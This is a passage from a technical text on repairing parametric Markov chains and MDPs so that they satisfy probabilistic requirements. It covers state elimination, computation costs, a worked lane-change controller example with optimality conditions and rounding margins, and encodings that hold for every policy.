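For the die with one coin, the probability of a 1 within three tosses is p²(1 − p), and within five tosses it is p²(1 − p)(1 + p²). Each further pair of tosses adds a term to the last factor, which approaches 1/(1 − p²), so the polynomials approach p²/(1 + p). With a fair coin, the first polynomial equals 1/8, so the die needs no repair if the requirement concerns only the first three tosses. The second equals 5/32, or about 0.156, so the die does need repair if the deadline is five tosses.

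Expected rewards obey similar equations. If r(s) is the reward in state s and e_s is the expected total reward until a run reaches a target, then e_s = r(s) + Σ P′(s, t) · e_t, with e_s = 0 in the targets. If each step of the overtaking car has a reward of 1, the expected number of steps is 1/(0.8 + w), which is 1.25 before the repair. The expected total is finite only if the run reaches a target with probability 1, and this condition again depends only on the graph.

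State elimination has to pass the reward of a removed state s back to each predecessor s₁:

r(s₁) becomes r(s₁) + P(s₁, s) · r(s) / (1 − P(s, s)).

The fraction 1/(1 − P(s, s)) is the expected number of visits to s once a run has entered it. Gainer and colleagues write P(s, s)/(1 − P(s, s)) instead, which counts only the repeat visits. Junges and colleagues give a version that includes the first visit.

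The constraint is much simpler if a repair changes only the rewards, as the second matrix of Chen and colleagues allows. Hutschenreiter and colleagues show that the expected total reward is then a weighted sum of the rewards with constant weights. Bounding this total gives a linear constraint whenever the reward changes are linear in the parameters.

### Why nested probability operators are harder

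All of this assumes that the target states are known in advance, but in a PCTL formula with one probability operator inside another, the set of target states depends on the parameters.

Take the die with one coin and the probability of ever reaching a state that satisfies Pr≥0.4(F one), that is, a state from which a 1 has probability at least 0.4. From HH, that probability is 1/(1 + p), which is always above 0.4. From H it is p/(1 + p), which reaches 0.4 when p is 2/3, and from the start it reaches 0.4 when p is about 0.863. The outer probability is therefore:

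| Probability of heads | States that satisfy the inner formula, apart from the outcome "one" | Probability of reaching one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | HH | p² |
| From 2/3 to about 0.863 | H, HH | p |
| Above about 0.863 | Start, H, HH | 1 |

The result jumps from 4/9 to 2/3 at the first boundary, so no single rational function describes it. Daws's theorem excludes nested operators for this reason.

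Hutschenreiter and colleagues handle nested formulas by working from the innermost formula outwards. For each subformula, they keep a list of cases, each pairing a condition on the parameters with the set of states that satisfy the subformula under that condition. With n states there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and the algorithm takes exponential time. Even with only one parameter, deciding whether some value makes the model satisfy a given PCTL formula is NP-complete. The one-parameter problem takes polynomial time if the formula only joins unnested bounds on reachability with "and", "or" and "not". A repair with several unnested requirements joined by "and" has one constraint per requirement. For nested requirements, a modeller could solve a separate optimisation problem for each case and keep the best solution, as long as there are few cases.

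### How long the computation takes

Bartocci and colleagues measured how much computation this step takes on their model of the Kaminsky attack. The model runs in continuous time, so they repaired the Markov chain of its successive jumps. They required the probability that the intruder poisons the server's memory to be at most 5%. The model grows with the number of name requests that the intruder triggers.

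| Name requests | States | Time to compute f | Smallest sufficient range of ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.39 seconds | 5 |
| 3 | 215 | 0.49 seconds | 14 |
| 5 | 1,237 | 15.8 seconds | 24 |
| 7 | 4,085 | 10.9 minutes | 33 |
| 9 | 10,182 | 168 minutes | 42 |
| 10 | 14,992 | 528.5 minutes | 47 |

Between the last two rows, the number of states grows by a factor of 1.47 and the time by a factor of 3.15, close to 1.47³. Gaussian elimination on a full matrix also takes cubic time. The optimiser's running time did not depend on the number of states. Once f is known, the optimiser works only with the parameters, and this model has just one.

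The number of parameters affects the size of f more than the number of states does. Jansen and colleagues describe a chain in which a run has to pass n tests in a row, passing test i with probability 1 − xᵢ. For this chain, f is the product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), which is short in factored form but has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out, or more than a billion with 30 parameters. A chain with 100 states and probabilities that are linear in the parameters can produce polynomials of degree at most 100. A polynomial of degree 100 has up to 5,151 terms in two parameters and up to about 97 million in five. For a fixed number of parameters, the time needed to compute f is polynomial in the number of states.

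### Faster elimination and smaller representations

The older tools spent much of their running time simplifying fractions. Without simplification, the degrees of the numerators and denominators can double at each elimination. Simplifying requires the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which is slow to compute when there are several parameters.

Fraction-free elimination avoids these divisors. It is a variant of Gaussian elimination that mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century, and Hutschenreiter and colleagues brought it to parametric Markov chains. In step m, the matrix entry a_ij becomes

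(a_mm · a_ij − a_im · a_mj) / d,

where d is the diagonal entry that the previous step used (1 in the first step). The division never leaves a remainder, so every entry remains a polynomial, and its degree grows steadily instead of doubling.

Whether the new method is faster depends on the model. On a chain with 5 states, 30 parameters and a transition between every pair of states, it took 2.1 seconds, while the two existing methods in the model checker Storm took more than 40. With 6 states and 42 parameters, it took 221 seconds, and both existing methods exceeded the 30-minute limit. On Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication whose model has 2,928 states but few transitions per state, the new method took 1,272 seconds and the existing methods took about 6. Hutschenreiter and colleagues attribute part of this difference to their program, which stored the whole matrix, including the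 zeros.

Gainer and colleagues instead store f as an arithmetic circuit, a graph whose nodes are parameters, numbers and operations such as addition and multiplication. The circuit contains each repeated subexpression only once. Each operation in the elimination adds one node, and no simplification is necessary. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) describes the use of such circuits to represent distributions compactly in probabilistic inference.

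On their benchmarks, circuits were often 20 to 120 times as fast as simplified fractions. For a version of Crowds with about 2 million states, the circuit method took 108 seconds to compute f and evaluate it at some 249,000 pairs of parameter values, while the tool PRISM ran out of memory. But the circuit method also ran out of memory on a version with 9 million states. On a model of a server that polls its clients in turn, it exceeded the one-hour limit at 3,072 states, although PRISM finished in 18 minutes. For models like these, methods that never compute f can be better.

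The order of elimination also matters. Removing a state with ten predecessors and ten successors can create a hundred new transitions in place of twenty. For the file-transfer protocol with 39,468 states, Gainer and colleagues' computation took 4 seconds when it eliminated states backwards from the targets, but ran out of memory when the order was random. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so tools use rules of thumb.

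Two further techniques reduce the work before or during elimination. *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification* (2013) splits the chain into its strongly connected parts, groups of states that can all reach each other, and keeps the polynomials in factorised form. Merging equivalent states can help even more. In tests by Hutschenreiter and colleagues, merging reduced a Crowds model from 25,103 equations to 40 and cut the time Storm's state elimination took to solve them from 173 seconds to 0.06.

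Storm, PRISM and the specialised tools PARAM and PROPhESY can all compute f. Jansen and colleagues report that computing f for an electronic circuit model with about 300,000 states took around 90 seconds, and the result had 4,640 terms. For a probabilistic network with 200 parameters, the computation took about 400 seconds and f had about 7.5 million terms.

An f of that size is useless to a human reader, but an optimiser only has to evaluate it. Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025) prove in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* that f always has a circuit of polynomial size, even where the written-out sum is exponentially long. They also show that the partial derivatives of f, which a gradient-based optimiser uses to choose how to change the parameters, have circuits of polynomial size.

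## Finding the cheapest repair: a lane-change controller

The lane-change controller that Ghosh and colleagues repaired in 2016 has only two repair parameters, so readers can check the published answer by solving the optimisation problem almost by hand.

### The controller and its two parameters

The controller takes over when the car gets too close to a slower vehicle in front. Its model has seven states.

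| State | Meaning | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Initial state | keepSpeed, keepLane |
| S1 | Moving to the left lane | keepSpeed, changingLane |
| S2 | Moving to the right lane | keepSpeed, changingLane |
| S3 | Staying in lane at the same speed | keepSpeed, keepLane |
| S4 | Staying in lane at reduced speed | reducedSpeed, keepLane |
| S5 | Moved to the left lane | changedLane |
| S6 | Moved to the right lane | changedLane |

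The model is a Markov chain, not an MDP with open choices, so each property has a single function f.

The probabilities come from simulated car traces. SRI International's *Systems and methods for machine learning using a trusted model*, a patent on the same method, lists eight traces with a weight for each. For example, the trace (0, 1, 5) represents a car that starts to move left and completes the move, with a weight of 87.22. Dividing each weight by the total for its state gives the probabilities out of S1, S2 and S3. The patent gives a weight of 98 for the trace (0, 1, 4), but this needs to be corrected to 9.8 to fit the constraint that Ghosh and colleagues published.

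The probabilities out of S0 follow from that constraint too. The weights would give each lane change a probability of 98/198, or about 0.495, but the constraint requires exactly 0.49. The simplest chain that reproduces the whole constraint is this one:

| Transition | Learned probability | With repair parameters |
|---|---|---|
| S0 to S1 | 0.49 | 0.49 − p |
| S0 to S2 | 0.49 | 0.49 − p |
| S0 to S3 | 0.02 | 0.02 + 2p |
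| S1 to S5 | 0.89 | 0.89 − q |
| S1 to S4 | 0.10 | 0.10 + q |
| S1 to S3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| S2 to S6 | 0.78 | 0.78 − q |
| S2 to S4 | 0.20 | 0.20 + q |
| S2 to S3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| S3 to S4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| S3 to S3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

So p makes the car less likely to begin a lane change, and q makes it more likely to abandon one and slow down. This is a reconstruction, and q could act on the transitions from S1 and S2 to S3 instead of those to S4. That would give the same f, because every car in S3 eventually slows down. The difference matters only for the third property below.

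### Three properties

Ghosh and colleagues checked three properties on this model.

| Property | Probability in the learned model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pr>0.99(F (changedLane or reducedSpeed)) | 1 | Holds without repair |
| Pr>0.8(F reducedSpeed) | 0.1817 | Repaired with p = 0.3609, q = 0.0601 |
| Pr<0.1(F reducedSpeed) | 0.1817 | Reported as infeasible |

The second and third properties favor opposite behaviors, so they are best read as test cases for the method rather than requirements on one car.

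The first property also holds for every permitted p and q. The only way to avoid S4, S5 and S6 forever is to stay in S3, and the probability of that is zero because of the graph alone.

The second property needs a repair. A car that never slows down must complete a lane change, and the probability of that is

(0.49 − p)(0.89 − q) + (0.49 − p)(0.78 − q) = (0.49 − p)(1.67 − 2q).

All other cars slow down, so f(p, q) = 1 − (0.49 − p)(1.67 − 2q). Multiplied out, the requirement is the constraint that the model checker PRISM produced for Ghosh and colleagues:

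0.8 < 0.0001(−20000pq + 16700p + 9800q + 1817).

The function is a polynomial rather than a fraction because the only loop in the chain, at S3, contains no parameter. Ghosh and colleagues minimised p² + q² subject to this constraint and others that keep the repaired probabilities between 0 and 1. In the chain above, they stay strictly between 0 and 1 if −0.01 < p < 0.49 and −0.1 < q < 0.78.

### The hyperbola

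Dividing the probability of a completed lane change by two turns the requirement into

(0.49 − p)(0.835 − q) < 0.1.

Replacing "<" with "=" gives the equation of a hyperbola. One of its branches crosses the permitted range and separates the parameter values that repair the model from those that don't. The unrepaired model, at p = q = 0, is on the wrong side. The cost is the squared distance from that point, so the cheapest repair is the point on the curve closest to it.

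| p | q on the curve | Cost p² + q² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| 0.1 | 0.579 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.490 | 0.280 |
| 0.3 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
| 0.361 | 0.060 | 0.134 |
| 0.370 | 0 | 0.137 |

The best repair relies mostly on p. Changing p alone costs only about 2% more than the best combination, while changing q alone costs three times as much. An engineer who prefers to adjust only one parameter could leave q at zero.

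The set of repairs is not convex, so a straight line between two repairs can leave the set. Halfway between the first and last rows of the table, for example, the probability of slowing down is only about 0.68. Without convexity, there is no general guarantee that the best point in a solver's neighbourhood is the best overall.

### The optimality conditions

At the cheapest repair, no small step can lower the cost without breaking the requirement. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions express this as equations, with the help of an extra unknown λ called a multiplier. For this problem they are:

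- 2p = λ(1.67 − 2q)
- 2q = λ(0.98 − 2p)
- f(p, q) ≥ 0.8
- λ ≥ 0
- λ(f(p, q) − 0.8) = 0

The left sides of the first two equations are the slopes of the cost in p and q, and the brackets on the right are the slopes of f. The equations therefore require the cost and f to increase most steeply in the same direction. If they didn't, moving along the curve could lower the cost. The last condition allows λ to be positive only if the requirement is met exactly. The limits on p and q would add similar conditions with their own multipliers, but those multipliers are all zero because the solution lies well inside the limits.

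If λ were 0, the first two equations would give p = q = 0, where f is only 0.1817. So λ is positive and f equals 0.8. Dividing the first equation by the second removes λ and leaves

p(0.49 − p) = q(0.835 − q).

Together with the equation of the hyperbola, this gives p ≈ 0.36095, q ≈ 0.06011 and λ ≈ 0.466. The cost is 0.1339. Ghosh and colleagues report the same values of p and q, rounded to four decimals. With their rounded values, the two sides of the last equation are 0.04659 and 0.04657, which agree to within rounding error.

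The multiplier is also the rate at which the minimum cost rises with the bound. Raising the bound from 0.8 to 0.81 would add about 0.0047 to the cost. If the rate is high, the modeller may want to consider whether the last percentage point of the requirement is worth the added cost.

### Local and global optima

Bartocci and colleagues note that a local minimum satisfies these conditions if the constraints are well behaved at that point, but that further conditions are needed to conclude that a point is a strict local minimum. Neither result rules out a cheaper repair farther away.

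In the lane-change problem, one can settle this with a short argument. Define

L(p, q) = p² + q² + 0.466(0.8 − f(p, q)).

For every repair, f is at least 0.8, so the last term of L is zero or negative and L is at most the cost. The quadratic part of L, p² + 0.93pq + q², is bowl-shaped, so L has a single lowest point. By the first two optimality conditions, that point is the solution found above. L equals 0.1339 there, up to rounding, so every repair has a cost of at least 0.1339 and the reported solution is the global optimum.

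Bartocci and colleagues give the general version of this argument. For any nonnegative multipliers, the minimum of L is a lower bound on the cost of every repair. The best such bound can fall short of the true minimum cost, but for the controller the two are equal because λ is below 1. With a multiplier above 1, L would no longer be bowl-shaped.

A stricter requirement is enough to create a second local optimum in the same model. Suppose that the car had to slow down with probability at least 0.955. Three points then satisfy all the conditions:

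| p | q | λ | Cost | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4625 | 0.0155 | 0.56 | 0.2142 | Global minimum |
| 0.1900 | 0.7600 | 2.53 | 0.6137 | Not a minimum |
| 0.1478 | 0.7692 | 2.25 | 0.6136 | Local minimum |

At the second point, moving along the curve in either direction lowers the cost. The third point is a true but shallow local minimum. A solver that stopped there would return a repair with almost three times the minimum cost, and its output would not reveal the problem. Ghosh and colleagues describe the solver's result first as a "local optimum" and then as "the optimal values", but in general only the first description is safe.

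### Choosing and starting a solver

Ghosh and colleagues name AMPL as their optimisation tool. AMPL is a language for writing down optimisation problems, and a separate solver does the numerical work. Bartocci and colleagues used Ipopt, an open-source solver for large non-linear problems. It is an interior-point solver, which replaces each inequality by a penalty that grows without limit as the point approaches the boundary. Leaving aside the limits on p and q, the controller's problem becomes

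minimise p² + q² − μ · log(f(p, q) − 0.8),

which the solver handles for smaller and smaller values of μ. Setting the slopes of this expression to zero gives the first two optimality conditions again, with μ/(f − 0.8) in the place of λ. With μ = 0.001, the solution therefore exceeds the bound by about 0.001/0.466, or 0.002. As μ shrinks, the solution moves towards the curve and this margin disappears.

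Bartocci and colleagues recommend starting the search at zero, the unchanged model. This makes sense because the repair should be close to the original. If the solver finds no solution, the problem is only "locally infeasible", and the analyst must either start again elsewhere or prove that no repair exists. Restarting is also sensible after a success. For the controller, one could use a coarse grid of starting points over the permitted range and keep the cheapest repair found.

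Restarts make it less likely that one has missed a cheaper repair, but they don't prove that none exists. Bartocci and colleagues point out that the parameters are bounded, so a constraint solver such as RealPaver can check global optimality. RealPaver works with intervals instead of single numbers. For example, if p is at most 0.3 and q is at most 0.2, then f is at most 1 − 0.19 · 1.27, or about 0.759, because f increases with both parameters. This excludes every repair in that box of parameter values. The solver keeps splitting the remaining space into boxes until it has excluded every repair cheaper than the candidate by more than a chosen tolerance. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of parameters, so this check suits problems with only a few.

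### Rounding, strict bounds and margins

The published repair doesn't quite satisfy the property. With p = 0.3609 and q = 0.0601, the probability of slowing down is

1 − 0.1291 · 1.5498 ≈ 0.79992,

which is below 0.8. The solver may well have held more digits, but anyone who builds the controller from the published numbers gets a model that violates its requirement. The shortfall is far too small to matter on a road. It does matter for a method whose purpose is to guarantee that a formula holds.

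This happened because the cheapest repair lies exactly on the boundary, which leaves no margin for error, and rounding lowered both parameters. Rounding up would have been enough in this model, since f increases with both parameters. The values 0.3610 and 0.0602 give 0.80010. In other models, such as the die with its three coins, some parameters have to rise and others have to fall, so rounding them all in the same direction is not always safe.

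Solving the problem with a slightly stricter bound is more reliable. The slopes of f at the solution are about 1.55 in p and 0.26 in q, and rounding to four decimals changes each parameter by at most 0.00005. So f changes by at most about 0.00005 · 1.81, or 0.00009, and a margin of 0.0001 covers the rounding. A margin of 0.001 also leaves room for the solver's tolerance. With a bound of 0.801, the cheapest repair rounds to p = 0.3616, q = 0.0599. These values give a probability of slowing down of 0.80095 and a cost of 0.1343, about 0.3% more than the minimum for the original bound.

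Because the property uses a strict inequality, there is no cheapest repair, as with a strict bound on the die. The point with cost 0.1339 has a probability of exactly 0.8, even before rounding, so it does not satisfy the property. Numerical solvers avoid the issue by treating ">" as "≥". Adding a margin resolves it properly, because the problem with f ≥ 0.801 has an exact minimum. The requirement that probabilities stay strictly above zero raises the same issue, which a small floor such as 0.001 can resolve.

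Whatever the margin, the last step should be to run an ordinary model checker on the model with the rounded numbers. Ghosh and colleagues ran this check after a data repair for the third property, in which they changed the training data and relearned the model. For the second property, the same check on the published values would have found a violation.

### A large change for a small perturbation

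Ghosh and colleagues describe model repair as a search for a small perturbation of the learned model. But a change of 0.36 in a probability is not small, and one transition in the reconstructed chain changes by twice that amount.

| | Learned model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to move left | 0.49 | 0.129 |
| Starts to move right | 0.49 | 0.129 |
| Stays in lane at the same speed | 0.02 | 0.742 |
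| Is in S3 at some point | 0.035 | 0.746 |
| Eventually slows down | 0.182 | 0.800 |

The repair changes the controller's behavior substantially, reducing how often it attempts a lane change from 98% of the time to 26%.

As a side effect of the repair, about three quarters of runs pass through S3, where the car stays behind the slower vehicle without braking. The chain has no transition from S0 to S4, and the fixed-graph condition rules out adding one, so a car that doesn't attempt a lane change must pass through S3 before it can slow down. This delay doesn't violate the property, which has no deadline. It would be better to give the model a direct transition for braking, or to require the car to slow down within one or two steps.

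A different cost function would not make the change much smaller. Summing the squares over all entries of the repair matrix, instead of over the parameters, gives a cost of 6p² + 4q². The lowest-cost repair is then p ≈ 0.354 and q ≈ 0.098, which uses q somewhat more but changes the controller almost as much. A large change is unavoidable with these two parameters because the learned model is so far from satisfying the requirement.

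A limit on the size of each change would have exposed this. If the modeller allowed changes of at most 0.1 in p and q, the probability of slowing down could rise only to 0.43, and the solver would find no repair within that limit. SRI International describes a procedure that first looks for a small correction and relaxes the limit only if that fails, so the engineer at least knows when a repair is large.

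### Why the third property came out as infeasible

The third property requires the car to slow down with probability below 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues applied parametric model checking and optimisation and report that this is an "infeasible problem". The printed polynomial alone doesn't imply infeasibility, because at p = −0.05 and q = 0 its value is 0.0982, which would satisfy the property.

Such a point is a repair only if it respects the limits on p and q. In the reconstructed chain it doesn't, because the transition from S0 to S3 would have a probability of 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08. The parameter p has to stay above −0.01, but most of the change can come from q. With p = −0.009 and q = −0.067, every transition in the table keeps a positive probability, and the car slows down with probability 0.0998. So if q acts on the transitions into S4, a repair exists, and its cost is much lower than that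 of the repair for the second property.

Two other sets of limits would explain the reported result:

- If q acts on the transitions into S3, whose learned probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, then q must stay above −0.01. The probability of slowing down can't fall below 0.155, so no repair exists.
- If the solver accepted only non-negative values of p and q, the lowest possible probability would be 0.1817, that of the unrepaired model.

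The first explanation seems more likely, because the general constraint in both papers by Ghosh and colleagues allows negative parameters, and their 2018 repair of a sensor network uses them. SRI International's patent repeats the example and gives a third explanation, that the search was restricted to a neighbourhood of the original model, with p and q as the only parameters. A limit on the size of the changes can't fully explain the failure, because the second property needed a change of 0.36 in p, while a decrease of 0.067 in q would have been enough for the third if q could fall that far. The restriction to two parameters is a more plausible cause, since according to the patent the model can be repaired to satisfy the third property once it has more parameters.

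So a repair is "infeasible" for a particular model, choice of parameters and set of limits on them, and a report of infeasibility should state all three. The decision mattered here because Ghosh and colleagues went on to change the training data instead in 2016.

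## Repairing a model so that the property holds for every policy

An MDP satisfies an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state only if its worst policy, the one most likely to reach that state, satisfies it. A repair changes the transition probabilities that determine which policy is worst, so it can fix the policy that violated the bound and cause another to violate it.

### How a repair changes the worst policy

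In a made-up example, a radio node sends each message over channel A, which loses 30% of messages, or channel B, which loses 20%. The repair may shift transmission power from B to A, which changes the loss probabilities to 0.3 − x for A and 0.2 + x for B. There are two policies, one for each channel.

| x | Loss on A | Loss on B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 (A) |
| 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 (A) |
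| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 (both) |
| 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 (B) |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 (B) |

The worst-case probability of loss is smallest at x = 0.05, where it is 0.25, so no repair satisfies Pr≤0.24(F lost) for every policy. Channel B meets the bound without any change and still does while x is at most 0.04, but channel A meets it only when x is at least 0.06. Policies that choose between the channels at random don't change this result, because their probability of loss is an average of the two channels' probabilities.

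Each policy has its own rational function, but the worst case, max(0.3 − x, 0.2 + x), is not a rational function. A rational function that equals 0.3 − x on an interval equals it everywhere, so it can't start increasing at x = 0.05. This is why Chen and colleagues could not directly apply the method for Markov chains to MDPs.

The worst policy also switches in the truck model. A reduction of v = 0.02 in the chance of a collision while overtaking brings that policy's chance of ever colliding down to 2.5%, the same as following. Beyond that point, following is the worst policy, so increasing v further doesn't help. To meet a limit of 2%, the repair would also have to change the probabilities for following.

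If one policy is the worst for all permitted parameter values, the modeller can hold that policy fixed and repair the resulting Markov chain. Whether such a policy exists can depend on small details of the model. *Exploring Schedulers in Parametric MDPs* (Arming, Bartocci and Sokolova, 2017) calls a policy dominant if it has the highest probability of reaching the target for every parameter value. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a two-by-two grid with a hole in one square, and sometimes slips to the left or right of its intended direction. At the edge of the grid, it can slip to only one side. One of the four policies is dominant if the probability of the impossible slip is added to the intended move, but none is if it is added to the slip on the other side.

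### One constraint per policy

The most direct encoding uses state elimination to compute a function f_π for each policy π and requires f_π(v) ≤ b for every π. The encoding only needs to include policies that fix one action per state, because the repair sets the parameters before anyone chooses a policy. Memory can help when a policy must be chosen without knowing the parameters. In an example from Arming and colleagues, two memoryless policies succeed with probability p and 1 − p, while a policy that remembers an earlier state succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)². But if p is known to be 0.8, the first memoryless policy succeeds with probability 0.8, and the policy with memory succeeds with probability only 0.68.

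The number of policies, which is the product of the numbers of actions in the states, already runs to millions for a four by four version of the robot's grid. Three corners offer two actions each, seven squares on the edge offer three, and four inner squares offer four, which gives

2³ · 3⁷ · 4⁴ = 4,478,976 policies.

Arming and colleagues computed the functions for all of them and found 2,010,270 distinct functions. This took 89,677 seconds (about 25 hours), even though the model has only one parameter.

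Leaving out the policies that are never the worst doesn't always shorten the list enough. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) gives a model with n + 2 states in which a run must pass n tests. In test i, one action succeeds with probability xᵢ and the other with 1 − xᵢ. Each of the 2ⁿ policies is the only optimal one for some parameter values, so none can be left out.

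A solver can still start with only the constraint for the policy that is worst in the unrepaired model. An ordinary model checker then looks for a policy that violates the bound in the result. If it finds one, the solver adds that policy's constraint and solves again. For the radio node with a bound of 0.26, the constraint for A gives x = 0.04. Channel B then loses 24%, which is within the bound, so this is a repair. With a bound of 0.24, the constraint for A gives x = 0.06, which raises the loss on B to 26%, and adding the constraint for B leaves no solution. If the solver finds the global optimum each time, every intermediate cost is a lower bound on the cost of the full repair, because the solver has used only some of the constraints.

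### One inequality per state and action

The other encoding avoids listing policies. It gives each state s a value variable y_s, which stands for the highest probability of reaching the bad state from s. The solver chooses the repair parameters and the value variables together, subject to these constraints:

- y_s = 1 if s is a bad state, and y_s ≥ 0 otherwise.
- y_s ≥ Σ P′(s, a, t) · y_t for every other state s and every action a available there, where the sum runs over all successors t.
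- y_s ≤ b in the initial state.

For the four by four grid, this takes 43 inequalities of the middle kind instead of more than four million constraints. For the truck model, where y is the value of the state "behind", the constraints are

- y ≥ 0.005 + 0.8y (following)
- y ≥ (0.04 − v) + 0.2y (overtaking)
- y ≤ 0.03.

The inequality for following requires only y ≥ 0.025. The one for overtaking requires y ≥ (0.04 − v)/0.8, so v must be at least 0.016, as in the repair of the truck model above.

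This encoding is sound for upper bounds because a value variable can't be less than the true probability. Under any policy, the inequality for the chosen action makes y_s at least the probability of reaching the bad state in one step, since the other successors contribute a nonnegative amount. Applying the inequality to those successors as well shows that y_s is at least the probability of reaching the bad state within two steps. After k rounds, y_s is at least the probability of reaching it within k steps, which approaches the probability of ever reaching it as k grows. So if the initial value is at most b, every policy satisfies the bound. The encoding also doesn't exclude any valid repair, because the true maximum probabilities satisfy all the inequalities.

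*Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) also uses a value variable for each state and relaxes the equations to inequalities, but it treats the policy as a further set of unknowns. Each state has one constraint, which weights the actions by the probabilities that the policy gives them. A solution consists of parameter values and one policy that satisfies the requirement, although the paper defines an MDP as satisfying a requirement only if every policy does. For the radio node with a bound of 0.24, the program could leave x at 0 and choose channel B. This is correct if the system's owner also chooses the policy. If the property must hold for every policy, the program needs a separate inequality for each action instead of policy variables.

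### Why lower bounds need an extra condition

For a requirement such as Pr≥0.9(F clear), the obvious approach is to reverse the inequalities. Let z be the value of "behind", where "clear" has value 1 and "collision" has value 0. Following gives z ≤ 0.195 + 0.8z, so z ≤ 0.975, and overtaking gives z ≤ 0.76 + 0.2z, so z ≤ 0.95. The largest z that satisfies both is 0.95, which is the minimum probability of reaching "clear".

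If the car has a third action, waiting, that leaves it behind the truck with probability 1, then the minimum probability of getting clear is 0, because a car that always waits never gets clear. But the inequality for waiting is z ≤ z, which is true for every z, so the solver can still choose z = 0.95 and report that the requirement holds.

The argument for upper bounds doesn't work for lower bounds. With the inequalities reversed, z is at most the probability of getting clear within k steps plus a remainder. This is useful only if the remainder shrinks to zero as k grows, but if the car keeps waiting, the remainder equals z for every k.

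The remedy is to set the value to 0 in every state from which some policy can avoid the target forever. One search of the fixed graph finds these states. If a policy can follow a cycle forever without reaching the target, every state in that cycle then has the value 0, so the remainder disappears. In the example, "behind" gets the value 0 and the requirement correctly fails. In a Markov chain, only the dead ends need to be set to 0.

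One can also turn the lower bound into an upper bound. Winkler and colleagues explain that the minimum probability of reaching a target is 1 minus the maximum probability of reaching another set of states, a set that depends only on the graph. It can consist of all states from which some policy can avoid the target forever. Without waiting, the only such state is "collision", so the minimum is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. With waiting, the set also includes "behind", where the run starts, so the minimum is 1 − 1 = 0.

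### Does MDP repair reduce to a set of non-linear programs?

Ghosh and colleagues claim that repairing a parametric MDP for a PCTL formula reduces to "an equivalent set of nonlinear optimization problems" with rational constraints. They put the proof sketch in a supplement and don't specify in the paper itself what the set contains.

Solving a separate program for each policy is not equivalent to requiring the property to hold for every policy at once. With a bound of 0.24, the program for channel A returns x = 0.06 and the program for channel B returns x = 0, but no single repair satisfies the bound for both channels.

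For a single reachability bound, the claim becomes correct if the program for each policy π minimises the cost subject to both f_π(v) ≤ b and the added condition that π is the worst policy at v. At every v, some policy is the worst, so every repair satisfies the constraints of at least one program, and the lowest-cost solution across all the programs is the lowest-cost repair. With a bound of 0.26, the program for A requires 0.04 ≤ x ≤ 0.05 and the program for B requires 0.05 ≤ x ≤ 0.06. The lowest-cost solution is x = 0.04.

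Winkler and colleagues use the same idea in a proof. They guess a policy, then use one inequality per state and action to check that it is optimal at some parameter values where the bound also holds. A PCTL formula with nested probability operators would also require splitting the programs into cases according to which states satisfy the inner formulas.

So the proposition is defensible, but the set can contain exponentially many programs. Ghosh and colleagues follow the proposition with a program that has a single constraint, f(v) ~ b, where ~ stands for the inequality sign. This program is correct only if the modeller has fixed a policy or one policy is the worst for all permitted parameter values.

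### How hard the exact problem is

The encoding with value variables is small, but its constraints multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values, so the program is generally not convex. Winkler and colleagues show that the problem itself is hard. Deciding whether any parameter values make every policy satisfy a given bound is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is NP-hard. This remains true even if the model has no cycles and only one state offers a choice of actions. With a fixed number of parameters, the question is in NP, so a proposed answer can be checked in polynomial time.

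Even writing down the best parameter values can be impractical. Winkler and colleagues show that fractions that exactly or nearly minimise the worst-case probability can need exponentially many binary digits. Chen and colleagues therefore look for approximate repairs. These are intended for systems that must adjust while running, such as storage systems whose components fail, where a reasonably good repair now is more useful than the best one later.

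### Dividing the parameter space into regions

The first of Chen and colleagues' two methods divides the parameter space into boxes, called regions. For each region, a constraint solver tries to prove that the property holds everywhere or fails everywhere. If it can prove neither, the algorithm splits the region and tries again. It stops when the undecided regions occupy less than a chosen fraction of the parameter space. They add the validity conditions for the repaired model to the property, so the solver checks both together.

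For the radio node with a bound of 0.26, let x range from 0 to 0.1. Halving every undecided interval four times gives this result:

| Range of x | Worst-case loss | Bound of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0375 | 0.2625 to 0.3 | Violated |
| 0.0375 to 0.04375 | 0.25625 to 0.2625 | Undecided |
| 0.04375 to 0.05625 | 0.25 to 0.25625 | Satisfied |
| 0.05625 to 0.0625 | 0.25625 to 0.2625 | Undecided |
| 0.0625 to 0.1 | 0.2625 to 0.3 | Violated |

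The lowest-cost point known to satisfy the bound is x = 0.04375, so the minimum cost is at most 0.04375², or about 0.00191. No repair lies below x = 0.0375, so the minimum cost is at least 0.0375², or about 0.00141. The true minimum is 0.04² = 0.0016, and further splitting would bring the two cost bounds closer together.

In general, Chen and colleagues evaluate the cost at the corners of the satisfied regions for an upper bound and at the corners of the undecided regions for a lower bound. If the cost is a sum of squares, its minimum over a region is at a corner unless some parameter takes both negative and positive values in the region. In that case, one has to evaluate the cost with that parameter set to zero. The lower bound should also account for the satisfied regions, in case they contain a point with a lower cost than any point in the undecided regions.

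The stopping rule is not ideal for repair because it measures the volume of the undecided regions rather than the gap between the two cost bounds. A region where every point has a higher cost than a known repair can't contain the minimum-cost repair, so there's no need to split it.

### Searching by sampling

The second method tests individual parameter values with an ordinary model checker. Each point v gets the score

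O(v) = g(v) if the property holds, and g(v) + 10,000 if it doesn't.

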